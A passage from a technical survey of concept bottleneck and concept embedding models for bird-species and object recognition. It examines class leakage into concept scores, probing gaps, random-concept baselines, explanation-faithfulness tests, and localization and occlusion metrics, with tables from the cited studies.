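The angle $\theta_j$ measures how well the image matches the concept. The length $\|g(x)\|$ scales all the scores together. In a CBM trained on CUB, Saralajew and colleagues found that the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. When they fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. Part of the drop in species accuracy may come from the narrower range of the new scores, which makes the class predictor harder to train.

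Joint training makes leakage worse because the class loss rewards any change to a concept score that helps separate the species, even if the change is unrelated to the concept. Saralajew and colleagues tested this in a network that computes each score from a small patch of the image. When the network was trained on the concepts alone, a classifier then fitted to its scores identified the species in 43% of photographs. Adding the class loss raised this to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

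Some models also give the class predictor more than the scores. The best known is the concept embedding model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues introduced in 2022 to recover the accuracy that CBMs lose when their concepts don't fully determine the class. For each concept $i$, a CEM does the following:

1. It computes two vectors from the image, $v_i^+$ for "present" and $v_i^-$ for "absent".
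2. A small scoring function turns the pair into a concept score $p_i$ between 0 and 1.
3. The model mixes the vectors in proportion to the score: $v_i = p_i v_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,v_i^-$.
4. The class predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

The user sees only the score $p_i$. Two photographs can both have a score of 0.95 for "red wing" and still give the class predictor different vectors, because the model computes $v_i^+$ separately for each image and can encode the shape of the bill in it. Correcting the score does not remove this information, because setting $p_i$ to 0 replaces the mixture with $v_i^-$, which the model also computes from the image.

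Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe leakage from the class into a CEM's concepts as present by design. They also found information about one concept in the vectors of another. Their score for class leakage uses mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$L_j = \frac{1}{H(Y)}\,\max\{0,\ I(s_j; Y) - I(t_j; Y)\} .$$

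Here $s_j$ is the model's value for concept $j$, $t_j$ is the concept's label, $Y$ is the class, and $H(Y)$ is the prior uncertainty about the class. The measure is 0 when the model's value is no more informative about the class than the concept's label is.

The leakage measure uses the label as its reference, which limits what it can detect. On CUB, a detector that recognizes the species from the head and outputs the species-level label for "red wing" has a leakage of exactly 0, although the concept isn't grounded. A low leakage score therefore cannot replace the tests of localization and evidence dependence.

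### Why random concepts classify well

Class accuracy does not reveal leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues show how a class predictor can rebuild a network's original features from random concepts. Suppose the network has $d$ internal values $a$, but on real images these vary in only $m$ independent ways. Then $a = Uz$, where $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers and $U$ is a fixed matrix. The random concept scores are $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a random matrix with one row for each of $K$ concepts, and $\sigma$ is an invertible squashing function.

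1. Undo the squashing, which gives $\sigma^{-1}(c) = Pa = PUz$.
2. Solve for $z$. There are $K$ equations and $m$ unknowns, and if $K$ is at least $m$, random equations almost surely have a single solution, $z = (PU)^{\dagger}\sigma^{-1}(c)$, where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse.
3. Rebuild the internal values as $a = Uz$.
4. Apply the original network's class weights to $a$.

For example, let $m = 2$ and let two random concepts compute $2z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ without squashing. Scores of 5 and 1 can only come from $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$. Neither concept means anything, but their scores together contain all the information the network had extracted from the image. Without squashing, the remaining steps are multiplications by fixed matrices, so a single linear layer can perform them.

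Real internal values don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. If they lie near a curved surface of $m$ dimensions, the number of random concepts needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$. The class predictor may then have to be nonlinear to make full use of these concepts.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random concepts on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, using an image network from CLIP. They kept the concepts fixed and trained only the class predictor. As they added concepts, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Concept sets from Broden, the knowledge database ConceptNet and GPT-3 barely beat random sets of equal size. Those concepts may still be meaningful, but their class accuracy is not evidence that they are. Anyone who reports class accuracy should also report the accuracy of a model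 with the same number of random concepts.

### Probing the scores

A more direct test is to find out how well the species can be predicted from the scores that the user sees. This needs a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values to measure what information they contain. Saralajew and colleagues used logistic regression in the following procedure:

1. Freeze the trained model and record its concept scores for every photograph. Record a thresholded copy too, in which each score is 0 or 1. For a CEM, also record the vectors that go to the class predictor.
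2. Fit one probe to each kind of value, with the species as the target.
3. Measure the accuracy of each probe and of the model itself on test photographs.
4. Subtract. The bypass gap is the model's own accuracy minus that of the probe on the scores. The encoding gap is what the probe loses when it gets thresholded scores instead of continuous ones. The embedding gap is what it gains when it gets the vectors instead of the scores.

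| Concept labels | Model | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on thresholded scores | Probe on vectors | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per image | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |
| Per image | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Species-level | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
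| Species-level | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |

With per-image labels, the CEM identifies 67.5% of the birds. The probe on the CEM's scores identifies only 52.2%, while the probe on its vectors matches the CEM. The vectors therefore contain class information that the scores lack, and a user who reads only the scores misses part of what the prediction depends on.

The ordinary CBM's bypass gap is only 1.0 point, but the model could still have leakage. Its scores alone give 57.2% accuracy, well above the 37.5% that a classifier reached from the workers' own labels. Most of the extra information is in the scores, where the bypass gap can't detect it, though some of it may be legitimate graded evidence.

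Hard scores would help little with species-level labels, because the encoding gaps there are small. The CEM's scores lose 0.1 points when thresholded and the CBM's lose 0.6, because the lists of zeros and ones already identify most species.

A weak probe would make the bypass gap look too large. To check for this, Saralajew and colleagues fitted a probe to the CEM's vectors, and with per-image labels it was slightly more accurate than the model itself. Logistic regression can therefore extract the class from the vectors, but the scores might be related to the class less linearly. On the workers' labels, a small neural network did better than logistic regression, so it would be sensible to fit one to the scores as well and use the higher of the two accuracies.

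Differences in training can also create a gap. The audited CBM's class predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, whereas the probe was trained on finished scores. An ordinary CBM is designed to predict classes only from its scores, so its gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points probably come at least partly from this difference in training, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge. The 1.0-point gap could also easily be chance, because the accuracies used to calculate it varied by roughly 1.5 to 2.7 points (one standard deviation) over three training runs. The CEM's gap of 15.3 points is too large to explain this way.

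Even a gap of zero would not prove that the model uses its scores, because a probe only measures what information is available. A CEM could still predict from its vectors when its scores contain the same information.

### Rebuilding a finished network's output from its concepts

Concept explanations can also be fitted to an ordinary network after training. These methods usually find a few directions in the network's internal values for each class, treat each direction as a concept, and assign it an importance score. The network never uses these concepts, so a tester has to check whether they account for its output.

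Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, do this with simple addition. If $P_{i,k}$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $i$ in an image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, the rebuilt output for the class is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,P_{i,k} .$$

They compare the rebuilt outputs with the real ones for every class, using two error measures. One is the average absolute difference between the raw outputs. The other converts the outputs to probabilities and computes $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$, the share of the probability that the explanation assigns to different classes than the model does.

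Earlier tests combined the concepts in more complicated ways. The test published with the ICE method first rebuilds the network's internal values from the concepts, then runs the network's real last layer on them. ConceptSHAP's test trains a small neural network to rebuild the internal values. To compare the tests, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations of a network that recognizes objects. The perfect explanation was the network's own last layer, and the other two replaced parts of that layer with random numbers. The table gives the share of misplaced probability according to each test.

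| Explanation | Simple addition | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Correct concepts, random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's test doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect random ones. ConceptSHAP's test gives its best result to the completely random explanation. The network trained for this test has about a million parameters and can learn to classify from random concepts, much like the class predictors on CIFAR-100.

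Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven explanation methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. The best, a sparse autoencoder, misplaced 19.5% of the probability. ICE's explanations agreed with the network on the most likely class for 98.9% of images but misplaced 62.8% of the probability, so agreement on the top class is a poor test of an explanation. One likely reason for the errors is that most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class, and these concepts describe other images poorly.

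The test covers only the last layer, where the model also computes a weighted sum. It is strict, which suits explanations that list concepts and their importances, because a reader can add up such a list but can't run a neural network in their head. The test doesn't check whether the concepts are grounded or whether people can understand them.

### Can leakage be harmless?

Almudévar and colleagues argue that CBMs never had a bottleneck, because training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the score from containing other information. They add a penalty that pulls each score toward a fixed target, such as 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The stronger the penalty, the less other information the score can contain.

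To measure what information remained, they trained classifiers to predict properties outside the concept list, such as the object's orientation in Shapes3D, which has no bearing on its shape. Knowing the CBM's internal values removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation. The figure was 40.9% for a CEM, close to the 42.7% for an ordinary network, and 0% with the penalty.

Removing information outside the concepts also lowers any accuracy that depended on it. When Almudévar and colleagues applied the strongest penalty to such information, shape accuracy on Shapes3D fell from 100% to 30.1%, about what color and size can support. On CUB, where they used only some of the attribute groups as concepts, species accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. They regard such losses as a sign that the model relies less on information outside the concepts. Some of that information remained on CUB even with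 the penalty, and they concede that removing it completely is difficult for varied photographs.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) instead adds an estimate of class leakage to the training loss, based on the formula of Parisini and colleagues. Its concept labels come from similarities between embeddings, so the estimate counts any class information that the labels contain by mistake as legitimate.

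Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects to the goal of removing all leakage. Concept lists are rarely complete, and a model that uses only an incomplete list has to be inaccurate. In this view, leakage is harmless if the model's values can be split into two parts. One part holds the concepts and is the only part that a correction changes. The other part, $R$, supplies what the concepts $C$ lack for predicting the class $Y$ from the image $X$:

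$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this split by adding a loss term that penalizes class errors the model still makes when every concept value is replaced with its true label. The class predictor receives correct concept values during training, and using them is probably the easiest way to reduce the loss. Randomly correcting concept values during training usually has a similar effect in CEMs. Without such training, several leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

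The main experiment used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A CBM with independent training, which has little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, which adds 500 unnamed values alongside the concept scores, identified 73.3% when trained with the new loss term. Its concepts were about as accurate as the CBM's (an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.939), and its accuracy after corrections was higher.

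Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as for two CBMs trained from different random starting points. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The hybrid's advantage of almost 26 points shows that the unnamed values matter a great deal.

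If correcting the concepts improves accuracy, that does not prove that the concepts drive the prediction. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without a concept loss and treated 22 of its internal values as concepts only when computing the new loss term. The network had no bottleneck, but correcting those values still improved its accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept list is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage. They can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but without leakage the concept scores do explain the model's output, which follows entirely from them. A user who wants to know why the model gave a certain answer loses some of that explanation with the hybrid. Leaked information may also be a background cue that stops working in a new location. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts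 this concern but treats it as a problem with neural networks in general.

The two sides agree more about design than about principle. Almudévar and colleagues suggest, as future work, keeping the concept values free of unrelated information and putting other useful information in a separate variable, which resembles Espinosa Zarlenga's split. With a linear class predictor, users could see how much each part contributes to a species' score. If the named concepts contribute 1.2 points to "red-winged blackbird" and the unnamed values contribute 5.4, the listed concepts explain only a small part of the prediction.

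## Measuring where in the image a concept is detected

A class prediction can depend entirely on the stated concepts even when the model detects those concepts in the wrong part of the picture. Localization tests compare the place where a model detects "red wing" with the place where the wing is. They need photographs on which people have marked the parts, and they usually follow these steps:

1. Match each concept to a part. On CUB, "red wing" goes with the marked points on the two wings, and "white underparts" with those on the belly and breast.
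2. Choose test photographs in which the concept is present and the part is visible.
3. Compute a map for the concept score. A map for the class score would mix the evidence for many concepts.
4. Compare the map with the marked part.
5. Average the results over the photographs of each concept, then over the concepts.

The last step gives rare concepts as much weight as common ones, which can change the score considerably. Yan and colleagues tested a jointly trained CBM on PACO-LVIS, a dataset of everyday objects with outlined parts. Its localization score was 45.1% when each concept counted equally, but 61.7% when each image-concept pair counted equally.

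### Four measures

$A^+$ is the map with its negative values set to zero, and $M$ is a mask that is 1 inside the part and 0 elsewhere.

Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a region $B$ by keeping only the locations above some threshold. It then divides the area that $B$ shares with the part by the area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|} .$$

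The score is high only if the highlighted region has about the same size and shape as the part. A map that highlights a single red feather scores low, even though the feather may be good evidence. The score also depends on the threshold. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) chooses the threshold using a held-out set of images.

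The energy-based pointing game (EPG) needs no threshold. It measures the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the part:

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,A^+_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} A^+_{hw}} .$$

This measure favors concentrated maps, so a map confined to one feather scores 1. A map spread evenly over the photograph scores the fraction of the photograph that the part covers, perhaps 0.30 for a large wing and 0.01 for an eye, which makes scores for parts of different sizes hard to compare. The marked region can also be a box around an object, as in the work of Rao and colleagues, in which case attribution to the background inside the box counts as correct.

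The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK) uses only the map's highest point $p$ and a single marked point $q$. It is the share of cases in which

$$\frac{\lVert p - q \rVert}{L} < \alpha ,$$

where $L$ is a reference length. Saralajew and colleagues mostly use $\alpha = 0.15$ and divide by 224, the width of their images in pixels, so the peak has to lie within about 34 pixels of the marked point. (Their text describes $L$ as the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, but their formula uses 224.) PCK rewards a peak near the marked point and ignores the rest of the map. A peak on the tip of a long wing can count as a miss if the marked point is in the middle of the wing.

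Huang and colleagues introduced the Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS), which also starts from the highest point. A hit occurs when a 90-by-90-pixel window around that point contains the marked part, and the CTS is the average share of hits. Yan and colleagues also use datasets with outlined parts, where they count any overlap between the window and the outline as a hit.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a map for "red wing" divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 cells, each 32 pixels wide. All cells are zero except some of these nine:

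| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the wing | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Upper half of the wing | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Lower half of the wing | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The wing fills the six cells in the lower two rows. The map peaks at the center of the cell with the value 6, which might be on the bird's neck. The marked wing point is 40 pixels below that peak.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
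| IoU, keeping cells of 3 or more | 1 shared cell out of 7 | 0.14 |
| IoU, keeping cells of 2 or more | 3 shared cells out of 9 | 0.33 |
| EPG | 10 of 20 units inside the wing | 0.50 |
| PCK at 0.15 | 40 / 224 = 0.18 | Miss |
| CTS | The window reaches 45 pixels down | Hit |

The map counts as a hit under CTS although its strongest evidence is outside the wing. The 90-by-90 window covers about 16% of the photograph, so many near misses can count as hits. The test is even more lenient when parts are outlined. The invented wing measures 96 by 64 pixels. If it is well away from the edge of the photograph, the window overlaps it whenever the peak falls within a surrounding area of 186 by 154 pixels, which is 57% of the photograph.

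Yan and colleagues acknowledge that CTS is an upper bound on how often the peak lies inside the part. In their results, it also depends strongly on the size of the part. On PACO-LVIS, a sequentially trained CBM had a hit rate of 34.4% for parts that cover less than 1% of the image and 88.0% for parts that cover more than 20%. A high CTS on large parts is therefore weak evidence of good localization and less informative than a low CTS on small parts.

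### Standard CBMs on bird parts

Huang and colleagues measured CTS on CUB for four existing kinds of CBM and one of their own. They built each kind on eight image networks, five convolutional and three transformers. They cropped the photographs to the bird because all of a small bird's parts could otherwise fall inside one window. For the existing models they used Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, because it localized best among the map methods they tried.

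| Model | CTS, convolutional networks | CTS, transformers | Species accuracy, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% | 77.2–81.5% |
| Hard CBM | 20.6–28.1% | 10.4–15.8% | 76.9–82.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3% | 12.0–18.4% | 77.6–81.2% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% | 77.3–82.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 62.8–70.5% | 42.4–47.2% | 78.6–83.7% |

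For standard CBMs, the window missed the marked part in roughly three quarters or more of cases, even though the test is lenient. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the concepts these models learn are untrustworthy. The figures are averages, so a concept may be located correctly in some photographs and not in others, but they strongly suggest that standard CBMs do not usually detect concepts at the named part. Species accuracy does not reveal the problem, because it is nearly the same for all five models.

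Some of the scores are no better than chance. If the images have the usual 224 by 224 pixels, a peak placed at random would hit a point near the middle about 16% of the time, and a point near the edge less often. The standard CBMs on transformers score below 14%. Their concepts may depend on other parts of the image, or Grad-CAM++ may work badly on transformers. CTS alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

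Huang and colleagues suspect average pooling is the cause. A standard CBM averages its grid of features over all positions before it predicts the concepts, which mixes features of the wing with those of the head and belly. Their model instead compares 2,000 prototypes with every cell of the grid, keeps the best match for each prototype, and computes the concept scores from these matches. To map a concept, it averages the similarity maps of the ten prototypes with the largest weights for that concept.

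They also add three training losses:

- One keeps the similarities between cells in the last layer close to those in an early layer, which is nearer to the pixels.
- Another makes the grid flip or rotate when the image does.
- The third pulls together the map centers of concepts about the same part and pushes apart those of concepts about different parts.

On the smallest convolutional network, adding these losses raised CTS from 44.6% to 62.8%. Training used no part locations, although the third loss requires someone to list which concepts share a part.

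The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new model's maps come from its prototypes and the other models' maps come from Grad-CAM++. Yan and colleagues later applied Grad-CAM to both kinds of model on CUB, using a CLIP transformer, and found the opposite order. A sequentially trained CBM had a CTS of 56.2%, and Huang and colleagues' model had 27.6%. The two studies also differ in their concept labels and cropping, so neither ranking is sure to hold in another setup.

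### The head as evidence for the wing

Computing each concept score from one small patch avoids the uncertainty about map methods. The patch-based network of Saralajew and colleagues scores a concept such as "red wing" in many overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels and takes the highest value as the concept score. No pixel outside the highest-scoring patch can have contributed to that score, so the location doesn't need to be estimated.

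They trained the network once with species-level labels and once with the workers' per-image labels, never using the marked parts. They then tested each version on image-concept pairs in which the concept was present, the worker was at least fairly certain, the network predicted the concept, and the part was visible. This left about 68,000 pairs for the first version and 77,000 for the second. The table gives the PCK at 0.15.

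| Part | Species-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species-level labels, the network detects most concepts at the head, including those that describe the body, wings and tail. Every bird of a species has the same labels, so any distinctive part of the bird predicts all of them, and the head is especially distinctive. A detector for "red wing" can therefore learn to recognize the heads of red-winged species and reach the same training loss as if it had learned to recognize the wing.

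Per-image labels make this shortcut less reliable. If workers marked "red wing" in some photographs of a species and not in others, a model can predict the difference from the wing but not from the head, which looks the same in both groups. This fits the higher scores for body and wing concepts.

The fall from 0.80 to 0.59 on head concepts may not mean that they got worse, because a detector that always peaked on the head would score well on all of them without telling a crown from a throat. Saralajew and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, using pairs of concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as "black wing" and "black crown". They measured how often a concept's peak was closer to its own part than to the other. The result was 0.519 with species-level labels and 0.569 with per-image labels, where chance is 0.5. Per-image labels helped, but the network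 still often confused parts that share a description.

Tail and leg concepts failed the test with both kinds of labels. Saralajew and colleagues point to the small size of these parts, their position at the edge of the bird and the coarse grid of patches. The grid probably matters little, because neighboring patches are only 8 pixels apart and the test allows an error of 34 pixels. Users of either version should assume that a score for leg color doesn't come from the legs.

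The tolerance also affects what such a test can show. Across all parts, PCK at 0.15 was 0.42 with species-level labels and 0.48 with per-image labels. At 0.50, which allows an error of 112 pixels, both versions scored 0.95, but this shows only that the peaks were somewhere on or near the bird.

### How far to trust the maps

Most CBMs use features from the whole image, so a tester has to choose a mapping method, and that choice can affect the result more than the choice of model. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) compares three methods on six kinds of CBM. They are Grad-CAM; Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a finer map of pixel gradients; and Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel value by its gradient. The table gives the EPG of a standard CBM on CUB and on two datasets with outlined parts. The model got at least 95% of concept labels right on all three datasets.

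| Map method | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

On CUB, a model's concepts look poorly localized with two of the map methods and fairly well localized with the third. The ranking of the models also changes with the method. The CBM of Almudévar and colleagues, which penalizes extra information in the concept scores, came last of the six with Grad-CAM and tied for first with Input×Gradient. The rank correlation between these two methods across the six models on CUB was −0.03. A claim that one CBM localizes better than another therefore needs support from more than one map method.

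All three methods score low on Pascal-Part, but this may be largely because the parts are small. A perfectly even map would get an EPG of 0.05 on a part that covers 5% of the image. Reporting the average part size next to the EPG would make the scores easier to judge.

Coarse maps put small parts at a further disadvantage. A common type of network ends in a 7 by 7 grid, with each cell 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. For CUB, Yan and colleagues mark an eye with a square whose side is 12% of the longer side of the bird's bounding box, or about 27 pixels if the bird fills the image. Even if a map put all its attribution into the cell containing the eye, only about 71% of it could fall inside the square. Smoothing the map during enlargement would lower this share.

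A finer grid doesn't solve the harder problem, which is that the features in one cell can carry information from elsewhere in the image. Consider a model that applies a linear layer to the average of $N$ cells. Its concept score is

$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p w^\top F(p) + b ,$$

where $F(p)$ holds the features in cell $p$. Each cell contributes exactly $w^\top F(p)/N$, and Yan and colleagues show that Grad-CAM recovers the positive part of these contributions up to scale. The map is then an exact account of the cells, but it still doesn't identify the pixels that determined $F(p)$. Even a misplaced peak is therefore inconclusive, because a cell over the head may encode the color of the wing. The patch-based network is a stronger test case because its cells can't draw on distant pixels.

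Another weakness of PCK and CTS is that they ignore everything except the peak. In the examples shown in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), Grad-CAM maps of earlier label-free CBMs often highlight irrelevant regions or several parts at once. If such a map peaks on the right part, both measures count it as correct. EPG would give it a lower score, so it makes sense to report EPG alongside a peak-based measure.

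The selection of test images can also hide errors. Saralajew and colleagues include only concepts that the network predicted correctly. CTS also covers concepts that the model missed, but only in images where they are present. If a "red wing" detector also responds to red berries behind birds with plain wings, both tests would exclude those photographs because they have no correct location to compare with. A builder can still collect these false positives and check where their maps peak, which may reveal the berries.

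Some concepts, such as size, overall shape and primary color, have no single location in the image. Saralajew and colleagues leave these out, and Yan and colleagues have no regions for 34 of CUB's 312 attributes for the same reason. The location of other concepts is debatable. Saralajew and colleagues match "upperparts" with both the back and the crown, so a detector that always responds to the head may be scored as correct for "brown upperparts". Anyone who publishes a localization score should therefore also list the parts matched to each concept and state how many of the model's concepts the score leaves out.

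## Removing the evidence to see whether the concept score falls

A heat map can peak on the right part of an image even when the concept score hardly depends on the pixels there. Jeon, Lee and colleagues trained the CBM in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* to detect each concept at the corresponding part, and tested it on ImageNet photographs of animals. The area that Grad-CAM highlighted for a concept contained the point marked for that part in 82% of cases. But when they blacked out the part, the concept score kept 88% of its value on average. The model could apparently still infer most concepts from the rest of the picture.

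### The removal test and its controls

To test whether "red wing" depends on the wing:

1. Choose photographs in which the wing is red and visible, and record the concept score.
2. Hide the wing, for example by blurring it, and record the new score.
3. Starting again from the original, hide a randomly placed area of the same size and shape.
4. Do the same with an unrelated part of similar size, such as the tail.
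5. Subtract the drop in each control from the drop for the wing, and average over the photographs.

The original score cancels out in the last step. If $x_{-r}$ is the photograph with region $r$ hidden, then

$$\big[s(x) - s(x_{-\text{wing}})\big] - \big[s(x) - s(x_{-\text{control}})\big] = s(x_{-\text{control}}) - s(x_{-\text{wing}}) .$$

Blurring a random area measures how much any blurred patch disturbs the network. But the random area often falls on the background, so a model whose concept score depends on the whole bird could still pass this control. Hiding an unrelated part of the bird would reveal that dependence.

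An invented example shows why the controls matter:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original photograph | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score with the wing blurred | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Score with a random area blurred | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Score with the tail blurred | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Raw drop for the wing | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Drop beyond the random area | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Drop beyond the tail | −0.01 | 0.22 |

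Blurring the wing lowers model A's score more than model B's, but blurring any other part of the image lowers model A's score by about the same amount. Only model B's score depends on the wing in particular.

### Changing everything except the evidence

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, also ask the reverse question, whether a score stays put when something irrelevant changes. They define a concept's local region as a smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine it, and propose three measures:

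- Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that an attacker can cause by altering only pixels outside the region. Despite its name, it does not measure leakage of class information.
- Locality intervention is the largest difference between the scores of two real images that have the same label for the concept.
- Locality masking compares the average change in the score when they black out the concept's own region with the change when they black out another concept's region.

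The first experiments used drawings with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shape in one position gives no information about the shape in another, so a network gains no accuracy by using the wrong position. The trained networks predicted every concept correctly, but the attack still moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. Scores moved more in deeper networks, even when the number of parameters stayed the same. Neither weight decay nor training on attacked images brought the average change below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

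This measure gives a worst case, because the attack can use pixel patterns that no photograph contains. A high value means that pixels outside the concept's region can change the score, but not that they normally do. The second measure avoids artificial images. It fell to 0.06 on the drawings and 0.14 on photographs once the training set included half of the available combinations of concepts, so varied combinations seem to help. On photographs, however, it does not isolate the effect of the surroundings, because two red wings also differ from each other.

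Masking comes closest to the removal test. Raman and colleagues ran it on CUB and COCO. COCO is a dataset of everyday scenes, and the concepts there were ten kinds of object. The table gives the average change in the concept score. ProbCBM is a variant that represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors.

| Model | CUB, own part hidden | CUB, other part hidden | COCO, own object hidden | COCO, other object hidden |
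|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, hiding a concept's own part has almost the same effect on its score as hiding another part. Filling the masks with the average color instead of black gives similar results. On COCO, the standard CBM responds more to the right object, perhaps because objects in a scene appear in more varied combinations than the parts of a species.

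The absolute size of these changes is harder to interpret because the average in the formula includes concepts that are absent from the image, whose scores have little room to fall, and treats rises and falls the same. But these two properties of the average affect both kinds of mask, so they probably don't explain why the two CUB columns are nearly equal.

Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs where possible, partly because the attack changed these models' scores less on the drawings. The masking results don't support this advice for CUB. A small response to irrelevant parts is a good sign only if the response to the relevant part is large, and on CUB both are close to zero.

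They also prove that a detector can predict a concept well without examining it. Suppose a model knows some other concepts perfectly, and $s$ of them provide clues. Each clue is present in at least a share $\beta$ of images, and when it is present, it points to the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Then some detector that uses only the clues has an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s .$$

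The second term is the chance that an image contains no clue, if the clues occur independently. With five clues that each appear in half of the images and are right 95% of the time, the bound is $0.05 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.08$. A tail detector could therefore be about 92% accurate without using the tail.

### What label-free CBMs keep after deletion

Saralajew and colleagues cite Jeon and colleagues for the finding that label-free CBMs keep 87 to 90% of a concept's score after its region is deleted. Both figures come from CUB. The range is wider across datasets, as the share of the score that remained shows:

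| Model | CUB | ImageNet animals | Fitzpatrick17k (skin disease) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 87% | 94% | 81% |
| VLG-CBM | 90% | 99% | 89% |
| Jeon and colleagues' model | 79% | 88% | 66% |

Jeon and colleagues drew boxes around the parts in a sample of images and set every pixel inside the boxes to zero. In the skin photographs, this removed the diseased area, but concepts that describe the disease kept most of their scores.

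The percentages make the scores look somewhat more stable than they are, because Jeon and colleagues converted each score to a value between 0 and 1 before comparing. On CUB, the label-free CBM's average score fell from roughly 0.86 to 0.75, which corresponds to a fall from about 1.8 to 1.1 before conversion, or around 40%. The test also has no control mask, so some of the fall may be a reaction to the black box itself. The low sensitivity is still worrying, but keeping 87% of the score does not mean that 87% of the evidence lies elsewhere.

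### The occlusion audit

Saralajew and colleagues tested a CEM and their patch-based network, both trained on species-level labels. They blurred the part that belongs to each concept and compared the drop in the concept's score with the drops from both controls, blurring random areas and blurring unrelated ones.

| | Patch-based network | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the concept score | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
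| Image–concept pairs | 69,228 | 25,994 |
| Drop with the named part blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Drop beyond a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Drop beyond an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the patch-based network's scores are cosine similarities and the CEM's are probabilities. Halving the first column would not fix this, because a probability near 1 changes little even when its logit falls a lot. If the logit falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. The models also differ in their image networks, the cropping of the photographs and the pairs tested.

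Comparisons within a column are safer. Hiding the named part hardly changed the CEM's scores, and hiding an unrelated part had almost the same effect. Yet blurring the named part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The prediction can change even when the scores barely do because a CEM predicts the species from its concept vectors. Measuring how often random masks change the prediction would help to separate the effect of losing the part from the disturbance caused by blurring.

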